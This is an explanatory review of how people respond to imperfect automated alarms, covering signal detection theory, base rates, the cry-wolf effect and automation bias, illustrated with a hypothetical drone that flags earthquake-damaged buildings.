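# How operators respond to automated alarms that may prove right or wrong, and what this means for drone flags on damaged buildings

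## What does an automated flag tell the person who receives it?

An automated alarm is a message that a machine issues when its measurements suggest danger. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, and collision-warning systems in aircraft and cars issue alarms, and drones that survey damaged buildings after a disaster can too. All of these systems make mistakes, and the person who receives an alarm often has to respond before anyone can find out whether it is right. Psychologists and engineers have studied since at least the 1980s why people sometimes follow alarms too readily and sometimes stop responding to them.

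In one hypothetical case, a drone photographs a street after an earthquake, and software flags one apartment block as likely to collapse. A rescue team is waiting outside, people may be alive inside, and the engineer who could inspect the block is an hour away. The team can go in, stay out, or spend some minutes looking for other evidence. How much weight they should give the flag depends partly on how good the software is. Even with a better camera, it would also depend on how many buildings in that street are really dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

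### Flags, resolutions and errors

A flag is an automated message that a case may be dangerous, sent before anyone knows whether it is. People in many fields call it an "alarm" or "alert". The flag is resolved when an inspection or later events show whether the case was dangerous. A flagged building proves either stable or high risk.

A flag on a dangerous building is a hit, and a flag on a safe building is a false alarm. A dangerous building without a flag is a miss, and a safe building without a flag is a correct silence (engineers usually say "correct rejection").

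Developers usually report a system's sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of safe cases that it flags. The team outside the apartment block already has a flag, so it needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged building is dangerous. The negative predictive value is the probability that an unflagged building is safe. Both predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of all the buildings that are dangerous. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators can form a rough idea of the predictive values from experience, but not of the sensitivity or false positive rate.

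### The alarm threshold

Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for picking out electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement. The theory places the evidence about each case on a single scale, where dangerous and safe cases occupy overlapping ranges. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, which tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can therefore only come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 can come from either, and measuring the pressure more carefully will not show which.

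Someone has to choose a decision threshold, or cutpoint, and treat every case that scores above it as positive. The drone's software, for example, might compute a damage score from cracks, tilt and missing walls. Some dangerous buildings have modest scores, so lowering the threshold reduces misses. It also causes more false alarms, since safe buildings that score between the old threshold and the new one are now flagged.

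In an illustrative mammography example from Swets and colleagues, radiologists who call for further examination whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% detect 80% of cancers and wrongly suspect 20% of healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they detect 95% of cancers but wrongly suspect 50% of healthy women. Because healthy women greatly outnumber women with cancer in a screening programme, the additional false alarms far outnumber the additional cancers detected.

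A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a system's sensitivity against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. To reach a higher curve, with greater sensitivity at the same false positive rate, the system needs evidence that overlaps less between dangerous and safe cases. The area under the curve measures how well the system separates the two, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect discrimination.

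A 1970s U.S. Air Force study, described by Swets and colleagues, shows how much the threshold for reporting a flaw can vary when nobody controls it. The investigators took 149 metal specimens, some of them cracked, to 17 air bases. There, 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, another method of finding flaws in metal. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every intact specimen. Accuracy differed widely between bases, but much of the variation in results came from how much evidence each technician required before reporting a crack.

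Designers of alarm systems usually set the threshold very low because a missed event usually does more harm than a false alarm. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, call this the engineering fail-safe approach. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, conclude that most decision aids are therefore prone to false alarms. Purchasing habits also contribute to false alarms. According to Swets and colleagues (2000), buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity without mentioning the false positive rate, and manufacturers were willing to comply.

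### The effect of the base rate

An invented example shows what such a threshold means for the team in the street. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 buildings in each of three districts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. In the first district, far from the epicentre, 2% of the buildings are dangerous. In the second 10% are, and in the third 40%.

| Invented figures, 1,000 buildings per district | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
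|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous buildings | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Safe buildings | 980 | 900 | 600 |
| Hits (90% of the dangerous) | 18 | 90 | 360 |
| Misses (10% of the dangerous) | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms (20% of the safe) | 196 | 180 | 120 |
| Correct silences (80% of the safe) | 784 | 720 | 480 |
| All flags | 18 + 196 = 214 | 90 + 180 = 270 | 360 + 120 = 480 |
| Share of flags that are true | 18 / 214 = 8.4% | 90 / 270 = 33% | 360 / 480 = 75% |
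| Danger among unflagged buildings | 2 / 786 = 0.25% | 10 / 730 = 1.4% | 40 / 520 = 7.7% |

The drone and its software are the same in all three districts, but a flag is right only one time in twelve in the first district and three times in four in the third. The absence of a flag is more reliable in the first district, where an unflagged building is almost certainly safe, than in the third, where about one unflagged building in thirteen is dangerous.

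The positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the base rate. The same result is easier to understand in odds. This drone flags 90% of dangerous buildings and 20% of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5, whatever they were before. In the middle district the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. The drone leaves 80% of safe buildings and 10% of dangerous ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag divides the odds of danger by eight. Because a flag only changes the odds from their starting value, a team needs some estimate of the base rate to turn a flag into a probability.

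Real base rates are often far below 2%. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would find 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags. *System operator response to warnings of danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the general point that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often has a low predictive value, because the danger is so rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) reaches the same conclusion for cars. Even if the sensors are good and rarely give a false alarm in a safe situation, only a small proportion of the alarms a driver hears will concern a real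 impending collision.

Unlike at an airport, the base rate may be high in a city where an earthquake has damaged a large share of the buildings. The system's main weakness is then that a building it doesn't flag may still be damaged. The 90% and 20% above don't indicate how accurate real drone systems are.

### The rule for acting

Whether the team should take a precaution depends on both the probability of danger and the loss from each possible mistake. Suppose the available precaution is to stay out of the building until an engineer has inspected it. Let C be the loss from staying out of a stable building, and let M be the additional loss from entering a dangerous building instead of staying out. If *p* now stands for the probability that this particular building is dangerous, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C from staying out and *p* × M from entering. These are equal when *p* = C/(C+M),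 so the team should stay out if *p* is higher than that and enter if it is lower.

Medical decision theory has the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's version, in which the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same fraction, with H in place of C and B in place of M. According to the paper, clinicians have not widely adopted the model because its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors treat. Doctors do usually weigh harm against benefit, but by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*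 (2023) gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy, in contrast, is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the cancer before they begin.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that entering a dangerous building without precautions is 20 times as bad as staying out of a stable one. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. In the district with a base rate of 2%, 8.4% of the flags are true, which is above the threshold. The team should therefore stay out of every flagged building and wait for the engineer, even though 196 of the 214 flags will prove false.

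Manzey and colleagues point out that an operator who decides by expected value and knows nothing about an alarm except its predictive value should respond to all such alarms or to none. In the middle district, if the team heeds all 270 flags, it takes 180 unneeded precautions, for a total loss of 180. If it ignores them all, it enters 90 dangerous buildings, for a loss of 1,800. If it heeds one flag in three at random because only one in three is true, it takes 60 unneeded precautions and enters 60 dangerous buildings, for a loss of 1,260. That is seven times the loss from heeding every flag, even though heeding a third of them feels proportionate.

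In practice, the difficulty lies in setting C and M. People under the rubble may die during the hour the rescue team waits. That possibility raises C, and it also lowers M, because the same people could die during a justified wait. If M were only four times C, the threshold would be 20%, and flags in the first district would no longer justify keeping the team out. M also shrinks if the precaution only partly removes the danger. The threshold depends on values too. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a factor for how heavily the patient weighs it, so two people who agree about every probability can rightly act at different thresholds.

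Besides acting on a flag or ignoring it, the person who receives it can often find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat at once above the upper one. A further test is worth its risks only between the two. A quick look at the columns of the apartment block is such a test.

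The designer who sets the alarm threshold has to make the same calculation. Swets and colleagues give the formula for the best cutpoint, which in the notation used here is S = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (C/M), where *p* is again the base rate. S is how many times more common the evidence at the cutpoint should be among dangerous cases than among safe ones. With M at 20 times C, the best S is 2.45 in the first district, 0.45 in the second and 0.075 in the third. The software should therefore require fairly strong evidence where danger is rare and very little where it is common. If a manufacturer ships one fixed setting for all three districts, it will be wrong in at least two.

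### Over-trust and under-trust

By this rule, a person over-trusts a system when they follow it more than its predictive value and the consequences of error justify, and under-trusts it when they follow it less. With the threshold at 4.8%, a team in the first district that ignores flags because "they are nearly always wrong" under-trusts the drone. In the third district, 7.7% of unflagged buildings are dangerous, so a team that enters them without precautions over-trusts the drone.

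People can follow a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting as if there is danger when the system raises a flag, and reliance means acting as if there is no danger when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction. As Manzey and colleagues summarise his account, false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance, though later experiments have shown that the two effects are not always so separate. The distinction still matters for the drone, because a team can comply too readily and rely too little, or the reverse, and a single figure for "trust in the system" would hide this.

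*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses similar words in a slightly different sense. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do. These definitions do not include the consequences of error. The difference shows when a rescuer thinks poorly of the software but still stays out of every flagged building, since both the attitude and the conduct may be correct.

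Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the most common labels for the resulting failures. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse, such as switching off a noisy alarm, largely to false alarms. They attribute the false alarms to designers who balance them against misses without considering the base rate.

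People make a commission error when they follow a wrong flag despite contradictory evidence, and an omission error when they overlook a danger because the system did not flag it. If a drone flags a block that is actually stable, a team that stays out makes a commission error if the engineer had already declared the block sound. If the team had no other evidence, staying out was a reasonable decision, even though it proved unnecessary.

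### Dangers that do not materialise

A false alarm, in the strict sense, is a flag on a building that was not dangerous when the drone flagged it. "High risk" describes the state of the structure, and whether the structure falls may depend on an aftershock that never comes. It is therefore a mistake to call a flag false because nothing bad happened afterwards, as people often do with warnings. If an engineer finds that the main columns have sheared, the flag was correct, even if the building stands until a crew demolishes it.

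Driving researchers make similar distinctions. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, separates collision alerts that are unnecessary because of sensor error from those that are unnecessary because the situation changed and the hazard ceased to be a threat. An earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to prove unnecessary. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, distinguish false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, in which the algorithm detects a situation that the driver can see but does not judge hazardous.

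A flag that states a probability can be correct even if the building turns out to be stable. Swets and colleagues mention a forecast that gives Hurricane Floyd a 33% chance of hitting a group of islands, which is not wrong if the storm turns away. Similarly, if software flags buildings that each have a 33% probability of being dangerous, two in three should turn out to be stable. Each of these counts as a false alarm in the table above, because the building was safe, but no single one is evidence that the software is faulty. It would be more worrying if every flagged building turned out to be high risk, since the true probability would then be well above the stated 33%.

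Testing such a system requires a series of resolved flags, and a short series can mislead. Even if 33% is exactly right, five flagged buildings in a row will all prove stable about 13% of the time, and ten in a row less than 2% of the time, if the buildings are independent of one another. Neighbouring blocks often are not independent, because the same firm may have built them to the same design on the same soil. Ten stable findings in one housing estate may then provide little more information than one or two.

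## How do false alarms and missed events change the way operators respond?

A team that has seen ten flagged buildings prove stable will probably respond differently to the eleventh flag. When people respond more weakly or slowly to alarms after experiencing false ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can control the share of alarms that are true and give people other tasks at the same time.

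### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

In the extreme case, false alarms can lead operators to stop responding to alarms altogether, an effect for which Onnasch and colleagues cite Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). In milder cases, operators respond more slowly. In a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues, as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the alarms were true, but became clearly slower when only 25% were.

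In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people respond to alarms. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required thought and manual control, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with an airliner cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy. According to Manzey and colleagues, these students answered every alarm when 75% were true, or none when 25% were.

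A team that heeds one flag in three at random in the middle district is matching, and its loss is seven times what it would be if it heeded them all. A consistent response is nearly always better. If a share *v* of the alarms is true and the operator answers a share *q* of them at random, the expected loss per alarm is *q*(1 − *v*)C + (1 − *q*)*v*M, with C and M as before. This loss changes linearly with *q*, so answering either all of the alarms or none of them always gives the lowest loss.

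If both errors are equally harmful and 75% of alarms are true, an operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. One who matches, answering a random 75% of alarms, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If the loss from a missed event (M) is 20 times the loss from a false alarm (C), answering every alarm loses an average of 0.25C per alarm. Matching loses 3.9C, almost 16 times as much, because a matcher ignores a quarter of the alarms and three quarters of those are real. Matching would lose the same 3.9C per alarm if only 25% of alarms were true.

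People match probabilities in many situations that have nothing to do with alarms. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices between options even when this lowers the total reward, and cites research that treats it as an instinctive response based on rules of thumb. Some people also think they see a pattern in a random sequence and try to predict it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that operators may also match because they are reluctant to ignore an alarm completely, so they answer a few as a compromise with their other work. Answering only some alarms makes sense if the operator has evidence about which ones are more likely to be true, but an operator who picks them at random has none.

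### Separate effects of false alarms and misses

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer argued that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. He reasoned that an operator who hears an alarm needs to know only how often alarms are correct, while an operator whose system is silent needs to know only how often silence means nothing is wrong. Operators who comply less answer alarms more slowly or less often. When they rely less on the system, they spend more time watching the instruments during silence and less time on other tasks.

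Researchers can test this account with a system that raises many false alarms but never misses a danger. If the account is right, operators should doubt the system's alarms but still trust it when it is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment on this question that Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens published in 2006. Pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft through a series of waypoints while searching for targets and monitoring four gauges for system failures. An imperfect aid sounded an alarm when it detected a failure. The gauges had green and red zones, so pilots could check an alarm very easily. More misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer predicted, but more false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance. The evidence was weak, because the measures were insensitive and pilots typically met only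 two or three more errors of one kind than of the other. When Wickens and others repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking, frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues then designed a stronger test, which also appeared as a journal article in 2007. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, students had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. Of the four groups of students, one had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers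 told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. After a true alarm, students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not slow their response to alarms.

False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to Meyer's account. The researchers measured joystick errors at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the aid that missed failures, but no more than 131 in the other two groups. The students with the false-alarm aid were apparently watching the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it had never missed a failure. They also detected failures less accurately than the students who had no aid.

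One weakness is that the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the miss-prone aid in only eight. The frequent sounds may themselves have distracted the students. The students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm that was almost certain to come, rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues point out that such preparation should have made the students faster, but they were slower. Their other explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so damage trust in the whole system. Joystick errors did not differ significantly between the two groups with imperfect aids, so the experiment does not show that false alarms harm other work more than misses do.

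### Shifts in the operator's threshold

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) measured how much evidence people required before declaring a danger, rather than indirect measures of trust such as response times and joystick errors. They showed 60 students blurred images of nine digits and asked them to decide whether a 3 was among them. In some blocks of trials, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared two seconds before the image. Other blocks had no cues, so the researchers could see how each student judged the images without help.

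They measure a student's threshold with a formula from signal detection theory, *c* = −0.5 × (*z*(H) + *z*(F)). H is the share of images containing a 3 that the student calls a threat, and F is the same share for images without a 3. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means the student is readier to say "threat". Compliance is the fall in *c* after a red cue, and reliance is the rise in *c* after a green one, both compared with the blocks without cues.

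For example, a student who says "threat" to 70% of images with a 3 and 30% of those without has a *c* of 0. If these shares rise to 90% and 60% after a red cue, *c* falls to −0.77, so compliance is 0.77. If the cue makes no difference, compliance is 0. This method separates students who follow the cue from those who often say "threat" anyway.

Wiczorek and colleagues divided the students into four groups. In two groups, 90% of red cues were correct, while green cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. In the remaining two, 90% of green cues were correct, while red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. The accuracy of the green cues did not significantly affect compliance, but the accuracy of the red cues affected reliance. When only 75% of red cues were correct, the students showed no reliance, even though 90% of green cues were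 correct.

False alarms therefore affected the response to silence here too, even though both kinds of cue were equally visible and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. This makes it less likely that false alarms have this effect simply because they are easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms. If so, any sign that the system is unreliable would make people reluctant to trust its silence.

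People may also judge a system as a whole instead of judging each part separately. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges, each with its own aid, during a simulated unmanned flight. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into a single estimate of reliability. If rescuers do the same, they might distrust a drone's reports of leaning walls because it often flags old cracks as new damage, even if it detects leaning walls very well.

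The students in the digit experiment would have scored better by always following the cues. With the less accurate cues, practised students distinguished the images no better than they did without any. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar result for an aid that gave both a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Although the aid was quite accurate, people combined its advice with their own observations very inefficiently, and did worse at this than pairs of people working together.

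### The 70% estimate

An aid that is wrong often enough may be worse than no aid. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which this happens by comparing experiments in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. According to Onnasch and colleagues, the comparison showed that a person and an aid together performed steadily better as the aid became more reliable, but worse than a person alone when reliability was below about 70% (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%). Reliability here usually means the share of all cases, dangerous and safe, that the aid classifies correctly.

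Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration. They pooled 12 studies and estimated the crossover at 65%, which is close to the earlier estimate but far less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right half the time could therefore be either useful or harmful. They found no crossover point for positive predictive value and no dependable relationship between predictive value and the aid's benefit.

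A more basic problem is that a single reliability figure depends on how many easy, safe cases are counted. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close to each other. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they gave it credit for a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly left unflagged, and below the interval when they gave it no credit for such pairs.

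The invented drone from the three districts has the same problem. Its reliability, the share of buildings it classifies correctly, is 80% in the first district, 81% in the second and 84% in the third, so it passes the 70% test in all three. But only 8% of its flags are true in the first district, compared with 75% in the third. A drone that never flagged anything would be 98% reliable in the first district. A team that knew only the drone's reliability could not tell whether to act on a flag.

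The estimate also applies only to tasks that people could do alone, because Wickens and Dixon included experiments in which people could see all the information the aid used. A rescue team in the street can't see the roof that the drone photographed, so even a poor aid may help if they have no other information about it.

Onnasch and colleagues tested the 70% figure with alarms that missed some malfunctions but never gave a false alarm. In a simple flight simulator, 65 students performed three tasks for 30 minutes, one of which was to monitor four engine gauges. Four of the five groups had an alarm for this task, which caught 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of malfunctions, depending on the group. Students without an alarm detected 73% of malfunctions. Student and alarm together detected 96% with the most reliable alarm and 91% with the least reliable, so even an alarm below the supposed 70% limit improved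 detection.

Although the least reliable alarm improved detection, it did not save attention. Eye tracking showed that students with this alarm came to look at the gauges about as much as those with no alarm. The students with the least reliable alarm also got worse at a joystick task over the three ten-minute blocks, while every other group improved, though all the groups finished at a similar level. Onnasch and colleagues warn that people may find it difficult to keep up this extra effort for much longer than half an hour.

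An unreliable aid does the most harm when people keep following it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people depend less on automation as it becomes less reliable, but may still depend on it when it is so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it.

### The option of checking an alarm

Most real operators can check an alarm before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. Manzey and colleagues studied how people respond when they have this option, in four experiments with 256 participants in total. Students acted as operators in a chemical plant. A red light meant that a container of the product was probably faulty, and a green light meant that it was probably sound. The students had to send each container for rework or let it pass. At the same time, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

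In every condition, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. Students practised with feedback and were then told exactly how often the system was right. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of error lost two.

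The main results for red lights were as follows.

| Share of alarms that are true | No check possible | Eight-second check possible | Check possible, but with another task to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Most people ignore nearly all | Checking is most common | Ignoring is most common |
| 30% | People ignore nearly all or answer some | Checking is most common | Checking is most common |
| 50% | Most people answer some | Checking is most common | Checking is most common |
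| 70% | Most people answer nearly all | Checking is most common | Complying at once is most common |
| 90% | People answer nearly all | Complying at once is most common | Complying at once is most common |

When the 56 students in the first experiment could not check the alarms, their average response rates looked like probability matching, at least where half or fewer of the alarms were true. But of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, three answered nearly all, and only 16 answered some and ignored others. Even these 16 generally answered more alarms than matching would predict. An average can therefore suggest that everyone matches when many people answer nearly every alarm or almost none. Claims of matching based on group averages should be treated with caution, although Bliss and colleagues did count individual students.

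In the second experiment, 80 students could check alarms by looking at a heat image that always showed whether the container was faulty. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. As a result, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true. When 90% were true, they made the right decision on 87%, because they often complied without checking.

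Checking so often was a poor use of time under the experiment's scoring. A student who ignored an alarm with a 10% chance of being true would score 1.6 points on average, and checking guaranteed two points, a gain of only 0.4. But a check took eight seconds, in which the student could have earned about 1.2 points doing arithmetic, based on how fast students in the first experiment completed orders when half or fewer of the alarms were true. By the same rough calculation, checking was clearly worthwhile when 50% of alarms were true, and barely made up for the time it took at 30% or 70%. If missing a faulty container had been far worse than reworking a sound one, as it might be in a real plant, checking even the least reliable alarms could have been sensible.

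Making the check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, where checking a container took about 14 seconds, 60 students checked only slightly less often. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, 60 different students also had to exchange coolant in a series of tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. They began to ignore alarms again when 10% were true, and complied with most alarms immediately when 70% were. Manzey and colleagues note that under high workload, earlier studies also found a stronger cry-wolf effect and, with moderately reliable aids, more compliance. Busy people seem to save time by treating every alarm alike, and how often the alarms are true determines whether they ignore or obey them.

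Students' responses to green lights gave some support to Meyer. In the first experiment, students in the three conditions where green lights were most often correct nearly always let those containers pass, although the share of false alarms differed greatly between conditions. But a small number of misses had a large effect in the second experiment, where students could check the containers. They checked almost none of those with green lights when 98% of the lights were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the additional task, they checked only about 9%. The researchers did not design these experiments to separate the effects of false alarms and misses, since changing the base rate alters both predictive values. The experiments by Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues are therefore better evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance.

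### The influence of perceived risk

Students in the chemical-plant experiments accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm far more readily than a 10% chance of a miss, although both errors carried the same point penalty. Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether this preference depends on how dangerous the situation seems. They gave 72 students another search for the digit 3, with a cue on each image and the option of a second look for two points. The researchers described the task to some students as screening for cancer with an alarm system, and to others as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

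Students checked more often when they thought they were looking for cancer, and this description mattered most when the system was prone to false alarms. They then checked many of the "no target" cues as well as the "target" cues. Even when both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time, students checked "no target" cues more often. This supports the idea that people are particularly reluctant to trust the absence of an alarm when a miss seems serious. The evidence is not conclusive, because the sorting task that was meant to be neutral still required students to look for a 3, so they may still have feared missing something.

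### Conditions that favour each response

In these experiments, being able to check alarms does more than anything else to prevent the cry-wolf effect, provided people have time to check. When people cannot check, they tend to ignore alarms that are rarely true, comply with those that are usually true, and respond least consistently to those in between. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2003 review by Bliss that found the same pattern for alarms that were true 50% to 75% of the time. No more than 12% of people gave an all-or-none response when they could check, but up to 52% did when they could not.

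In the chemical-plant experiment, ignoring alarms was often the best way to earn points because false alarms and misses carried the same penalty. Ignoring them would be a serious mistake in the first of the three districts, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm when misses are much more harmful and operators cannot check whether an alarm is right, so that the decision does not depend on their experience of false alarms.

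A rescue team that can quickly inspect a flagged building's columns is more like the students who could check alarms, and a team with many streets to cover is more like those who also had to exchange coolant. The comparison is only approximate. The students answered an alarm with a click, whereas a rescue team may have to abandon a search. The students' check was also always right, but a quick look at a building with sound columns may miss other damage.

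## Why do people accept a wrong flag or overlook what was never flagged?

The students in the chemical-plant experiments checked most alarms when they had time, but operators do not always use the evidence in front of them. When people rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence themselves, psychologists call it automation bias. It can lead them to follow a wrong flag (a commission error) or overlook a danger that was never flagged (an omission error).

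### The same task with and without an aid

An aid causes people to miss an event only if they would have noticed it without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, therefore gave 80 students the same simulated flying task but gave an aid to only half of them. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. The aid announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned the students who had it that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

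The task contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the gauges or the map showed that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

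These students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore follow a system too closely even while underrating it, which is another reason to distinguish what people think of a system from how they act on it.

Students without the aid outperformed those with it only on the 12 events that the aid got wrong, a limit that the published abstract omits. On the other 88, the aided students responded correctly to 83 on average and the unaided students to 72. Over all 100 events, the aided students were ahead by about 89 to 84.

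### The false engine fire

Professional pilots also followed a wrong flag. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. The flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the cockpit alerting system falsely announced an engine fire.

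Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. But in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been present. This makes it hard to learn from interviews why people follow a wrong flag. A pilot who sincerely remembers an instrument confirming the alarm may have misread it or never looked at it.

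Checking one instrument against another is also a demanding kind of reasoning. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) contrasts it with early flying, when pilots judged height and distance from several unreliable cues outside the aircraft, often by intuition. Modern displays are far more accurate, but pilots can trust them only if they are consistent with each other, and checking this takes analysis. The paper cites an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which their setting of "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. They saw the digits they expected and could have found the mistake only by checking them against the mode.

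### Whether people looked at the other evidence

People might follow a wrong flag because they never look at the evidence against it, or because they look but give that evidence too little weight. They might also feel that the machine has taken over responsibility for the decision.

Skitka tested the first two explanations with written scenarios. If people give instruments too little weight, they should favour the computer even when they see both its report and the instrument readings. She asked 70 students to imagine a damaged aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time she stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1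 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

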